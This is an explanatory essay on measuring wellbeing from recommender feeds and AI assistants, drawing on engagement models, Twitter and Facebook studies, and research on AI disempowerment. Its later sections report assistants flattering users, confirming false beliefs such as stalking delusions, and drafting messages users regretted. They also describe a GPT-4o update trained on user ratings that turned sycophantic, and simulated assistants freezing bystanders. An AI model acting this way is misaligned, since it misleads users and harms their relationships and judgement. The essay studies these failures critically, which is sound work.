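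Horn's theory gives the later self some role, because it also counts the options the person will find attractive in future. If the army gave the recruit a taste for drill, every parade would become an attractive option, although he would have found the prospect awful beforehand. Horn therefore also needs to explain when a change in someone's tastes is an improvement.

The man at breakfast wants the same things he wanted when he opened the app at eight the evening before, including to take the course. He has since learned what he lost by spending the evening on the app, which is a good reason to prefer his later verdict to the rating he gave at eleven.

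## What the measures show about recommender systems

The log of the man's evening records nine choices to watch a video, but not when he had seen enough. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) presents a mathematical model of how such a log can mislead a company. In the model, the company wants only to benefit its users, but it can observe how long they stay and not how much they gain, so it treats longer sessions as better.

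### An impulsive self and a reflective self

Kleinberg and colleagues model each user as two decision-makers. The reflective self decides whether to open the app, and compares the videos with whatever else the user could be doing. The impulsive self reacts only to the current video. If that video appeals to the impulsive self, the user goes on to the next one, whatever the reflective self would prefer. If not, the reflective self decides whether to stay.

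Four numbers describe a session:

- $v$ is the average value of a video to the reflective self while she still wants to watch.
- $W$ is the value of what she would otherwise do in the same time.
- $q$ is the chance, after each video, that she still wants more.
- $p$ is the chance that a video hooks the impulsive self. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness" and compare it to the pull of a bowl of potato chips.

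The user wants $1/(1-q)$ videos on average, and gains $v - W$ from each. After that, further videos are worth nothing to her, but she keeps watching until one fails to hook her. This adds $p/(1-p)$ videos on average, and each costs her $W$. Her average session length $T$ and net benefit $S$ are therefore

$$T = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad S = \frac{v-W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}.$$

If $S$ would be negative, she doesn't open the app, and both figures are zero.

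Suppose a viewer has $v = 3$, $W = 1$ and $q = 0.8$. She wants five videos on average, which give her $5 \times (3-1) = 10$ more than she would get from doing something else. If $p = 0.8$, she also watches $0.8/0.2 = 4$ videos she doesn't want, so her benefit falls to $10 - 4 \times 1 = 6$.

| Chance that a video hooks her ($p$) | Videos she wants | Videos she doesn't want | Session length | Net benefit |
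|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 4 | 9 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 5 | 9 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.95 | – | – | 0 (she stays away) | 0 |

As $p$ rises to 0.9, the company sees Lena's sessions nearly triple in length, while her benefit falls by 90%. At 0.95 she would watch 19 unwanted videos and her net benefit would be −9, so she quits, which Kleinberg and colleagues call going "cold turkey". They prove that if a company can change only the moreishness of its content, the setting that produces the longest sessions leaves the user with no net benefit. For Lena, this happens when $p$ is $10/11$ and she watches 15 videos.

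A company could also lengthen her sessions by making the videos more interesting. If she wanted to watch nine videos and none of them hooked her, she would gain $9 \times 2 = 18$. The log would record nine-video sessions, just as it does when $p$ is 0.8 and she gains only 6.

Users can be better off with more moreish videos if those videos are also more valuable. Suppose raising $p$ from 0 to 0.5 also raises the average value of a video from 3 to 3.5. Lena watches one video she doesn't want, but her net benefit is $5 \times 2.5 - 1 = 11.5$, which is more than she got when $p$ was 0.

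Engagement can also be a misleading measure when users have no impulsive self. Someone mending a tap might need either two good videos worth 3 each or six padded ones worth 1.5 each. If the time each video takes is worth 1 to her, she gains $2 \times 2 = 4$ from the good videos and only $6 \times 0.5 = 3$ from the padded ones, though she watches three times as many. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, in their model, whenever the most engaging content differs from the most beneficial, it is either more moreish or holds people's interest for longer while giving them less per item.

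The model assumes that the reflective self's preferences are the real ones. Sugden would object that people may have no hidden ranking of real preferences, and some people who plan a strict evening are glad when they abandon the plan. The model also assumes that users can predict their average benefit before they open the app. Someone who underestimated how often the videos would hook her might keep returning to an app with $p$ at 0.95 and lose 9 every time. The company would then not get the warning that comes from users quitting.

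### What surveys can add to the log

Many platforms ask users how satisfied they are with a session or an item, but they get orders of magnitude fewer answers than clicks, so YouTube predicts the missing ratings. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using the answers to check when engagement is a reliable guide to satisfaction. A platform should rely less on session length if the changes that lengthen sessions also tend to lower satisfaction, but it can keep using its viewing data if the two rise together.

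A company could also plot satisfaction against session length. In the model, when videos are valuable but very moreish, the benefit rises with session length and then falls. With $p$ at 0.9, Lena's nine-video sessions are worth about 3.7 to her on average, and her thirty-video sessions about −5.7. A company that found this pattern would have a reason to help people stop watching.

This works only if people can judge the session when they answer. The man rated his evening too early, so his rating of 4 would have made a long session look good. The company would also need to compare long and short sessions by the same person, since people who watch for three hours may differ in other ways from people who watch for ten minutes.

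Researchers can also ask people how much time they wanted to spend and compare the answer with the log. Some call the excess "regretful use". In the model, it averages $p/(1-p)$ videos. The man wishes he had stopped after an hour, when he had watched about three of his nine videos, so about six were unwanted. If six were his average, $p$ would be $6/7$, or about 0.86.

Regretful use helps a company work out how moreish its content is, but Kleinberg and colleagues warn against simply minimising it. People who never open an app have no regretful use, and Lena was better off with a better selection and one unwanted video than with a worse selection and no unwanted videos. Some people may also give a low figure because they feel they ought to watch less.

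The same reasoning applies to individual features of an app. Kleinberg and colleagues describe a reminder to take a break as an item of little value that neither hooks users nor satisfies their wish to watch. Suppose a company replaces one item in ten with a break that is worth nothing, never hooks Lena and never makes her want to stop. In the model, the new mixture has the average properties of its parts. If $p$ was 0.9, it falls to 0.81, her sessions shrink from 14 items to about 10, and her net benefit rises from 1 to about 5.2. If $p$ was 0.5, the breaks mostly get in her way, and her net benefit falls from 9 to about 8.6.

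Autoplay's effect on users should also depend on what it plays. A company that asked only about regret over the whole app could miss this difference, and would learn more by asking separately about videos users searched for and videos that autoplayed.

### Tweets that people say they want

Milli, Carroll and colleagues compared engagement with users' stated preferences on Twitter (now X) in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023). At the time, Twitter ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, including replies, retweets and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes. The company's experiments had shown that people spent more time on Twitter with this ranking than with a list of recent tweets from the accounts they followed, so by revealed preference, users preferred the ranking.

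In February 2023, researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users through a website that pays people to take surveys. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets Twitter's algorithm would have shown each person, and hid them during collection. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. They mixed the two sets in random order and asked, among other things, whether the person wanted to see tweets like each one.

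People who follow angry accounts will see angry tweets under any system, so the list of recent tweets is a useful comparison. Participants rated the algorithm's tweets as angrier than the recent ones, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostile towards the other political side, by 0.24. Participants also felt angrier themselves, by 0.27 standard deviations, and slightly happier, by 0.12.

Overall, users wanted the algorithm's tweets slightly more than the most recent ones, by 0.06 standard deviations, so engagement and stated preference favoured the same feed. But for political tweets, where the algorithm most strongly favoured angry ones, users preferred the most recent tweets by 0.18 standard deviations.

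Ranking tweets by what people say they want has drawbacks as well as benefits. Milli and colleagues simulated this by scoring each tweet 1 if the person said they wanted it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they didn't want it, then selecting the top ten of each person's twenty or so. The resulting feed contained less anger, sadness and anxiety than the one Twitter's algorithm chose. It was also less partisan, but almost entirely because it dropped tweets from the other political side. It contained less hostility towards the reader's own side but about as much towards the other, apparently because people didn't mind hostility aimed at their opponents.

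A variant of this feed that broke ties in favour of tweets without such hostility avoided much of the problem. Both feeds were exploratory, and the researchers could choose from only about twenty tweets per person, half of which Twitter had already selected for engagement. A company with millions of tweets to choose from might find civil ones from the other side that people would like.

The audit supports a fairly narrow conclusion about wellbeing. Participants answered questions about each tweet instead of scrolling past most of them, and Milli and colleagues couldn't rule out that they got tired of answering. They were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users generally. More importantly, the audit measured what people wanted to see, and the researchers didn't ask them a month later whether they were glad they had seen it. Someone may not want to see political tweets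 but still think afterwards that she was better off knowing the news.

### Five weeks without Facebook or Instagram

A different test is to take the platform away and see whether people feel better. The largest study of this kind is *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025). Academics collaborated on it with researchers at Meta, which owns both platforms. The academics had the final say on the analysis, and Meta couldn't block publication.

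The researchers ran two experiments before the 2020 US election, with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent at least 15 minutes a day on the platform. They offered a randomly chosen 27% of participants $150 to deactivate their accounts for six weeks, and offered the others $25 to deactivate for only the first week. Everyone therefore knew they were in a study about leaving a platform, and the experiments compared five further weeks away with five weeks of ordinary use. Before and after the experiment, participants reported how much of the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed or anxious.

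The researchers combined the three answers into an index. Leaving Facebook improved it by 0.060 standard deviations and leaving Instagram by 0.041. These effects are small, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. On the original scale, the average change was equivalent to about 3.8% of people saying they were happy "often" instead of "sometimes".

| | Facebook | Instagram |
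|---|---|---|
| Participants who completed the final survey | 17,802 | 13,480 |
| Improvement in the index (standard deviations) | 0.060 | 0.041 |
| Significant after correction for testing many outcomes | Yes | No |
| Change in use of the platform (minutes a day) | −37 | −20 |
| Change in use of all phone apps (minutes a day) | −9 | No clear change |

For comparison, psychological treatments such as cognitive behavioural therapy improve wellbeing by 0.27 standard deviations on average, according to a review that Allcott and colleagues cite. Leaving Facebook had about 22% of this effect and leaving Instagram about 15%, although the paper gives these percentages the other way round.

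The effects might have been larger if people had spent the freed time differently. Those who left Facebook spent about three-quarters of it on other apps, and those who left Instagram spent all of it on them. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, $W$ was often the value of some other feed. The experiment is therefore better evidence about how Facebook compares with TikTok or YouTube than about how it compares with dinner with friends.

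Leaving Instagram seemed to help women aged 18 to 24 the most, improving their index by 0.111 standard deviations. The researchers hadn't planned this comparison, and the differences between the four groups of men and women by age narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance ($p = 0.062$). The result is therefore weak evidence that Instagram affects young women more than other people, but it is a good reason to run another experiment on them.

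Earlier experiments found larger effects on average. Allcott and colleagues identified seven in which people gave up social media for at least a week, with a weighted average effect of 0.11 standard deviations. The estimates ranged from 0.02 to 0.47, and the studies at both extremes were small, with 151 and 140 people respectively. The 2025 estimates are much more precise, which makes them the best guide to the average effect of leaving one platform for a few weeks.

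Choice and mood gave different results in these experiments. People had used the platforms every day without being paid and accepted payment to stop, which suggests that they valued access. Yet they felt slightly better without it. These results conflict less than they seem to, because mood is only part of what people care about. Someone might accept a little more anxiety in return for news of her cousins. The group that stayed away longer also received $125 more, which could account for some of the small improvement in mood.

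The experiments also excluded the people whose choices showed the strongest attachment to Facebook. Meta invited 10.6 million users, and 673,388 clicked on the invitation, but only 43,249 agreed to deactivate for $25 a week and completed the enrolment survey. People who would have asked for $100 a week couldn't take part, so the experiments don't show whether they would have felt better or worse without Facebook.

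### Leaving alone and leaving together

Each person in the deactivation experiments left while nearly all of their friends stayed. This matters if people value a platform partly because they don't want to be the only one who isn't on it.

In an invented example, a student would rate her life 10 if Instagram didn't exist, 7 if she and all her friends used it, and 3 if only her friends did. While her friends use it, using it too makes her 4 points better off, so she would want to be paid to leave. But she would be 3 points better off if it disappeared. An economist who asked only how much she would need to be paid to leave would conclude that Instagram benefits her.

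*When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025) estimated how much college students benefit from TikTok and Instagram. The estimates come from incentivised experiments, in which participants' answers have real consequences, rather than from satisfaction ratings. By the standard measure, which takes other people's use as given, both platforms benefited the students. The estimated benefit became negative once the researchers included the harm to people who stay off a platform that others use. The 2023 working paper reported that large shares of each platform's active users would prefer it not to exist.

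On this explanation, the student could think carefully every morning rather than act on impulse and still be right to open Instagram, because the option she would most like isn't available and she can't make it available by changing her own behaviour. Her choice is good evidence that she prefers using Instagram to being left out, but it isn't evidence that she is glad Instagram exists. Ferreira's confirmed choice wouldn't show that either, since the student would confirm that she wants to repeat her choice in the same conditions.

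The usual test of a platform change would also miss the problem. A company that gives a new feature to a random 1% of users and compares them with everyone else measures the feature's effect on people whose friends mostly don't have it. If the feature leaves people who stay off the platform worse off, most of that harm falls on people outside the test.

The students' preferences may not be typical, because college students probably suffer more than most people from missing what their friends are doing. A retired man who uses Facebook to follow a gardening group might lose nothing if he left while others stayed. Allcott and colleagues say their experiments couldn't measure the effect of many people leaving at once. If the students are typical of young users, the small improvement from quitting Instagram individually could understate what young users would gain from quitting together.

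### Whether the field has a theory of welfare

Results for the same few platforms differ depending on whether researchers measure engagement, stated preference, mood or willingness to pay. In *Like It or Not*, Khosrowi and Beck (2026) argue that researchers who build recommender systems have no principled way to respond to these differences, because they haven't worked out how preference, choice and welfare are related.

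Khosrowi and Beck question the usual justification for recommender systems, which is that a system estimates what users prefer and then finds items that are good for them. This justification assumes that satisfying people's preferences makes them better off, and that a system can learn the relevant preferences from data about behaviour. They say that most of the field has no explicit theory of which preferences matter for welfare. Researchers instead refer loosely to economic theories that psychologists, economists and philosophers have criticised for decades. It is therefore doubtful whether the systems have any real information about welfare. Khosrowi and Beck want researchers from several disciplines to provide the missing foundations.

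Some researchers do state how they connect choice with welfare. Kleinberg and colleagues define a user's benefit separately from her behaviour, as do Uğurel and Yabe. *Welfare-Optimized Recommender Systems* (2022) proposes using prices to build systems that maximise welfare instead of clicks. These examples are compatible with the claim that most researchers do not state the connection, and an explicit theory can still be wrong.

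The proposal based on prices, for example, relies on Luce's axiom, under which adding an option doesn't change the relative odds of choosing between two others. Suppose a viewer is equally likely to pick a comedy or a documentary, and the app adds a second comedy that is almost identical to the first. If the two comedies are equally likely to be picked, the axiom implies that each film now has a one-third chance. But the viewer would probably still pick the documentary about half the time. In the standard model that uses this axiom, the value of a menu of $n$ equally good options rises with $\ln n$, from 0.69 for two films to 1.10 for three, even though the second comedy adds almost nothing to the viewer's choice. *Welfare-Optimized Recommender Systems* acknowledges that the axiom may not always hold.

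A stronger reply is that a company doesn't need a complete theory of wellbeing to make some decisions well. As Hausman argues, choices made under the right conditions are evidence of wellbeing whichever theory is true. A woman who searches for a recipe video, watches it to the end and saves it has probably found it useful. Hardly anyone, whatever their theory, would say a random video would have served her just as well.

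Researchers can also learn people's preferences before a system makes any recommendations, and then test whether the system helps them. In the experiment in *Consumer Choice between Recommendation Algorithms* (Schleef, 2026), participants revealed their preferences and then made choices with the help of personalised algorithms. They chose options with higher expected value when an algorithm served only their own interests. In an earlier draft, from February 2026, Schleef reported that participants were willing to pay for better recommendations but underestimated how much they would gain. If this holds outside the laboratory, letting users pick their own algorithm would help them less than it should, and their picks would be an unreliable guide to which algorithm was best for them.

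This reply works when the measures agree, as they roughly did for tweets in general. It fails for political tweets, where a company has to decide whether to follow what people read or what they say they want to read. Hersch made the same objection to Hausman about governments. Evidence can narrow the disagreement, for instance by showing that people linger on a tweet because it made them angry, but somebody still has to decide whether they are better off angry and informed or calm and uninformed.

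Letting users decide wouldn't entirely avoid the problem. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022) points out that people already express their values through platform controls such as upvotes and reports of abusive posts. A company could combine these into a single score, as in an election. But it would first have to choose what people vote on and how to add up the votes, and some people would misreport their preferences to get better recommendations. The paper concludes that no method is value-neutral and that designers remain responsible for these choices.

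*From Engagement to Empowerment* instead proposes the capability approach, which judges how people are doing by what they are able to do and be. This suits systems that recommend jobs or courses, because a person can gain an opportunity without clicking on it that day. It is less helpful for systems that recommend videos for an evening's entertainment, and designers would still have to decide which abilities matter.

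Khosrowi and Beck therefore seem right about the hard cases. Their criticism applies less to a recipe search than to the claim that a feed is good for people because they keep scrolling. A company that makes this claim needs to explain why time spent should count for more than a user's own statement that she doesn't want to see the tweets she is reading, and it can't rely only on the fact that she is still reading them.

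## What the measures show about AI assistants

An AI assistant takes part in a user's decision, whereas a video app offers a viewer items to choose from. Suppose Marta missed her sister's birthday dinner, the two fell out, and Marta asks an assistant what to do. It can tell her whether she was in the wrong, write a message to her sister, and send it if Marta gives it access to her phone. It also affects which options she considers. If it replies with two versions of a text message, she may never think of visiting her sister with flowers.

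In Hausman's account, Marta's choice is good evidence of what is good for her only if her beliefs about her alternatives are true. Some of those beliefs now come from the assistant, which makes her choice weaker evidence. Her satisfaction is also weaker evidence, because she will rate the advice based on a view of the quarrel that it helped to form.

### Distorted beliefs, values and actions

In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues tried to find out how often assistants mislead people in this way. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude assistant. The team analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude that took place between 12 and 19 December 2025. To protect users' privacy, they had language models label the conversations, then worked from the labels and from summaries of similar conversations.

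They count a person as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that she has false beliefs, makes value judgements that aren't authentically hers, or acts against her values. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant might convince her that the forest is degraded scrubland, pressure her into ranking economic needs above the environment when she doesn't really agree, or draft a public comment for her that doesn't express her position.

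Transcripts rarely show what a person's values are, so the researchers mostly measured "disempowerment potential", the risk that one of these things will happen. A doctor has this potential over a patient because the doctor controls prescriptions and explains the illness, but a good doctor uses that position for the patient's benefit.

One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A more capable one then rated each kind of potential in the remaining conversations as none, mild, moderate or severe.

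| Kind of potential | A moderate case | A severe case |
|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | The assistant supports a questionable belief | The assistant confirms a delusion about a government plot |
| Distorted value judgements | The user asks it to say whether she is a good person | The user trusts only the assistant's ethical guidance |
| Distorted actions | The user regularly asks what to do about significant decisions | The user hands over many decisions in different parts of her life |

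Severe potential to distort beliefs was the most common severe rating, at 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Each of the other two kinds was rated severe in one in 10,000 to one in 1,000 conversations. These rates are low, but a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs.

Moderate or severe potential was much more common when people asked about their personal lives. It appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and about 5% of those about health, but in less than 1% of those about software development, which accounted for about 40% of all use.

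These figures are approximate. In a test, more than 95% of the model's ratings came within one level of a person's rating. That standard isn't very demanding on a four-level scale, because a rater who called everything "mild" would also be within one level of "none" and "moderate". The screening step also missed slightly more than a tenth of the conversations that deserved a moderate or severe rating.

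Claude distorted users' beliefs more often by agreeing with something they already suspected than by inventing facts, which was rare. Users then built on its agreement. In some severe cases, it told people that everyday coincidences proved someone was stalking them. The distorted beliefs were most often about what another person was thinking or feeling, as when Marta asks whether her sister is jealous of her. Users' actions were most often at risk of distortion when they asked for complete scripts and seemed to send them to partners or relatives word for word.

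### Ratings and regret in the same conversations

Some transcripts contained signs that harm had already happened. In 0.048% of conversations, or about 720, the user had apparently adopted a false belief. In 0.018%, or about 270, the user had acted against their own values, typically by sending a message Claude had drafted. Some of these users came back and wrote things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". Sharma and colleagues found no similar signs of distorted value judgements in the sample. They think the true rates are higher, because people who regret following advice may never return to say so.

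They also compared user ratings across more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential of each of the three kinds received a larger share of thumbs-up than average. The share was also above average when users had taken on false beliefs, but well below average when the transcript showed that users' value judgements or actions had been at odds with their values.

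The ratings in the last group are low partly because the researchers often relied on users' expressions of regret to find the cases. Someone who has just written that Claude made her do something stupid is unlikely to press thumbs-up. A rating can reveal this kind of harm if the user has noticed it by the time she rates the conversation. Marta will probably rate her message before her sister replies, when she may not yet know whether it did any harm.

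Neither satisfaction nor regret reliably reveals false beliefs. Most of the users who had taken on a false belief still held it at the end of the conversation, so they saw nothing to regret. They could also be satisfied, like the investor who gives five stars to the adviser who is secretly losing his savings. If the groups of 720 and 270 don't overlap, nearly three-quarters of the cases of apparent harm involved false beliefs, and a company that searched for regret would miss most of those cases. It would have to check the beliefs themselves, which is possible for a claim about vaccines but much harder for a claim about what Marta's sister secretly thinks.

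The high ratings for conversations with disempowerment potential are harder to interpret. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that these ratings may reflect a lasting wish to defer to someone else, which can be reasonable. For example, someone who panics when writing difficult emails may be right to be pleased with a script. The ratings also come from different people in different conversations, so we can't tell whether the same person would have preferred a less agreeable reply.

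### Experiments with flattering assistants

Researchers can answer that question with an experiment that gives similar people different replies. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three such experiments, with 2,405 participants in total. Sycophancy here means excessive agreement or flattery.

The researchers found that, across 11 leading models, AI assistants affirmed what users had done 49% more often than people did. The Decoder, a news site, describes a question from someone who had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park with no bins. The most popular answer on Reddit was that visitors should take their rubbish home, but OpenAI's GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable".

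Cheng and colleagues (2025) describe two experiments in detail in an earlier version of the paper. In one, 804 participants read about an invented dispute in which most people had judged the writer to be in the wrong. They then read an AI reply that either took the writer's side or didn't, and answered questions as if they were the writer. In the other, 800 participants discussed a past dispute of their own for eight rounds with a flattering or non-flattering assistant. The flattering assistant endorsed people's actions about as often as commercial models do.

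| Effect of the flattering assistant, compared with the other one | Invented dispute | Own dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right (seven-point scale) | +2.04 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship (seven-point scale) | −1.45 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the replies | +9% | +9% |

Participants also trusted the flattering assistant more and were more willing to use it again. A company that judged the assistants by ratings and return visits would therefore have preferred the flattering one.

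The flattering replies were less likely to mention the other person or their point of view, which may be why they made people less willing to apologise. If the assistant never mentions the sister's side, Marta may not seriously consider apologising, and she won't know that the conversation left something out.

Being less willing to apologise isn't always bad. A woman whose sister bullies her may be better off if she stops apologising. The researchers asked about people's intentions straight after the conversation, so the results don't show whether anyone apologised or whether they were later glad of their decision. Both groups also had an AI reply, so the other assistant may have caused part of the gap by making people more willing to apologise than they would have been with no advice. We still think the experiments are a strong reason not to judge advice by immediate ratings. The replies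 that people rated more highly also changed what they planned to do, and a company couldn't tell from the ratings whether the change was for the better.

### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and began to withdraw the update three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

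One cause was a new reward signal (a score that developers train a model to raise) based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI as saying that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but that the update had weakened the influence of the company's primary reward signal.

An invented calculation shows how adding a useful signal can have this effect. Suppose the primary signal gives an honest reply 7 and a flattering one 5, while users' ratings give the honest reply 4 and the flattering one 8. If the ratings have a weight of $w$, the totals are

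$$\text{honest: } 7(1-w) + 4w = 7 - 3w, \qquad \text{flattering: } 5(1-w) + 8w = 5 + 3w.$$

The honest reply wins as long as $w$ is below one-third. A developer could therefore raise $w$ from 0 to 0.3 without changing the winner, but raising it to 0.35 would reverse the result.

In another passage, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, OpenAI wrote that besides the ratings, the update included changes to memory and to how recent the model's data was. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but together they may have made the model more sycophantic.

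OpenAI had some warning before the launch. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, some testers felt that the model was slightly "off". But OpenAI had also run A/B tests, which give different versions to different groups of users, and the users' positive reactions persuaded it to go ahead.

Users complained once the model was public, so dissatisfaction eventually exposed the problem, but the flattery was unusually obvious. An assistant that took Marta's side only slightly too often might get better ratings for years without anyone complaining.

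Instead of training directly on raw ratings, developers often train a preference model to predict which of several replies people would prefer, and use its predictions as the reward. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 prompts designed to tempt an assistant into taking over the user's judgement and generated 32 replies to each. Selecting the replies that the preference model scored highest barely changed the share that were disempowering. That is better than the raw ratings would suggest, but training on these scores wouldn't correct the problem either. The test could have missed a small effect, because the model that graded the replies was inconsistent.

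### Training an assistant to expand people's options

Some researchers avoid ratings and train assistants to increase a person's influence over what happens next, whatever the person's goals are. In machine learning, this influence is called empowerment. *Who's in Charge?* counts a prisoner as empowered if he understands his situation and acts on his values, but he has very little empowerment in the machine learning sense because he can change hardly anything.

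Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, give the standard definition, which Klyubin and colleagues introduced in 2005:

$$\text{empowerment at } s_t = \max_{p(a_t^n \mid s_t)} I(a_t^n;\, s_{t+n} \mid s_t).$$

Here $s_t$ is the current state, $a_t^n$ is the person's next $n$ actions, and $s_{t+n}$ is the resulting state. $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much an observer would learn about the resulting state from knowing the actions. The maximum is over all the ways the person could choose her actions. If each action always has the same result, empowerment in bits is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different states she can reach.

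For example, suppose a woman on a grid can stay where she is or move one square up, down, left or right.

| Her position | Squares she can be on after one step | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Middle of an open floor | 5 | 2.32 bits |
| Corner | 3 | 1.58 bits |
| Corner, with a box blocking one way out | 2 | 1 bit |
| Boxed in completely | 1 | 0 bits |

A robot that moves the box out of the corner raises a person's empowerment from 1 bit to 1.58 bits. It can do this without knowing where she is going or having her rate its work.

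The disadvantage is that empowerment counts every reachable state, attractive or not. Suppose she can get to four rooms, so her empowerment is 2 bits. The robot can unlock either a garden she longs to sit in or four empty cellars. The garden would raise her empowerment to 2.32 bits and the cellars to 3, so the robot unlocks the cellars. In simple cases like this one, ranking situations by empowerment is the same as ranking them by the number of options, whereas Horn would count only the garden.

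The maximum is also hard to compute, so recent studies use "effective empowerment", which is the mutual information given how the person actually behaves. Oddly, this measure gives someone who knows what she wants a lower score than someone who wanders at random. If the woman visits each of her four rooms equally often, her effective empowerment is 2 bits. If she goes to the kitchen nine times out of ten and splits the remaining visits equally between the other rooms, it falls to about 0.63 bits, although every door is still open.

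### A coding assistant that stops early

Ellis and colleagues applied the idea to an assistant that suggests code while a programmer types. Such assistants often start with useful code, then write a long passage based on a wrong guess about what the programmer wants. The researchers reasoned that writing predictable code gives the programmer little influence over how the program turns out, so the assistant should write that code and stop when the programmer has a real decision to make.

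They trained the assistant on existing programs. From a random point in a program, they took the longest continuation that a language model considered likely enough:

$$i^* = \max\{\, i : -\log_2 \hat\pi(\text{next } i \text{ tokens}) < \eta \,\}.$$

A token is a short piece of text, $\hat\pi$ is the language model's estimate of the continuation's probability, and $\eta$ is a threshold. With $\eta$ at 0.32, the continuation must have a probability of at least about 80%. If the next four tokens have probabilities of 0.98, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.60, the first three have a combined probability of 84%, but adding the fourth lowers it to 50%, so the assistant learns to write three tokens and stop.

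In simulations, a language model playing the programmer solved competition problems at nearly three times the rate it did with an assistant trained on stretches of code chosen regardless of how predictable they were.

The researchers also tested the method on 18 people, who tried a programming problem with each of two assistants without knowing which was which. One was trained by the new method, and the other was an untrained model that could suggest up to 20 tokens at a time. Fourteen of the 18 said they would enjoy using the trained assistant more. Participants accepted 8.08% of its suggestions, compared with 6.18% of the other's, and deleted less of what they had accepted.

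The new assistant made about 208 suggestions per person, compared with 333 from the old one. On these averages, people accepted about 17 suggestions from the new assistant and 21 from the old one. Most people preferred the new assistant, but a company that chose between them by counting accepted suggestions, as a video app counts views, would have picked the old one.

This result is encouraging, but it is only indirect evidence about options. The method treats hard-to-predict text as a sign that the programmer has a decision to make, and never measures what she can do next. The study with people also used a much looser threshold than the simulations. It was set at $\eta = 4$, which allows any continuation with a probability of at least one in sixteen. All the tests used competition problems, where the goal is clear. In Marta's case, the most predictable next sentence might be an angry one,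 and an assistant that completed it would save her some typing without helping her decide whether to send it.

### Options taken from somebody else

Increasing one person's empowerment can reduce another's. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a scheduling assistant that keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms for a manager, so the rest of the team can't find anywhere to meet.

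One study simulated a user, a bystander and an assistant on 400 randomly generated five-by-five grids with walls and movable boxes. One assistant was trained to increase the user's effective empowerment, looking three steps ahead. Another was trained to infer the user's goal and help her reach it. The table shows how often each assistant left the bystander with less empowerment than an assistant that acted at random did.

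| What the assistant could do | Trained to increase the user's empowerment | Trained to infer the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The two kinds of training made no clear difference when the assistants could do little, but they made a very large difference when the assistants could freeze the bystander. Yang and colleagues suggest that the assistant trained on the user's goal treated the bystander as an obstacle. The other assistant's calculations already allowed for a bystander moving at random, so it had less reason to freeze anyone.

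The comparison with a random assistant makes some of these results look worse than they are. In one layout, the bystander started in a corner behind a box, and the trained assistant left the box there because moving it didn't help the user. A random assistant would sometimes have moved the box and let the bystander out. This difference counts as disempowerment in the study, although the bystander would have been just as stuck with no assistant.

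The researchers also trained an assistant to increase the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. In 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, the new one increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. But the user reached her goals less often. The sum gave both people equal weight, and there is no obvious reason for a personal assistant to give a stranger either the same weight as its owner or no weight.

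These percentages come from tiny simulated worlds, so they are not evidence of how often real assistants harm bystanders. But they show that a company could measure its users' options perfectly and still miss harm to everyone else, just as a test of one student leaving Instagram misses the effect on her friends.

### Asking people weeks later

*Position* (2026), by Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, returns to asking users, but after they have had time to see how things turned out. The paper argues that every company with an assistant should offer at least one opt-in mode optimised for long-term wellbeing. It cites a 2025 study by Luettgau and colleagues in which people readily followed an AI's personal advice but their wellbeing didn't improve.

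In this mode, users would agree to answer questions days or weeks after a conversation, such as whether they regretted what they did or had made progress towards a goal. Researchers could also use established questionnaires on life satisfaction. Developers would first use the answers to evaluate the assistant, and would train it on them only after checking that they measured something real. Users would choose a role for the assistant: a concierge that does what they ask, a collaborator that thinks with them, or a coach that challenges them. When the assistant disagreed, it would briefly say why, and the user could overrule it.

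Anderson and colleagues illustrate the need for this with the example of someone who keeps asking whether a love interest is pulling away. "They're probably just busy" is a kind answer and may well be true. But after weeks of such answers, the person may have put off looking honestly at the relationship, and no rating of a single reply would show that.

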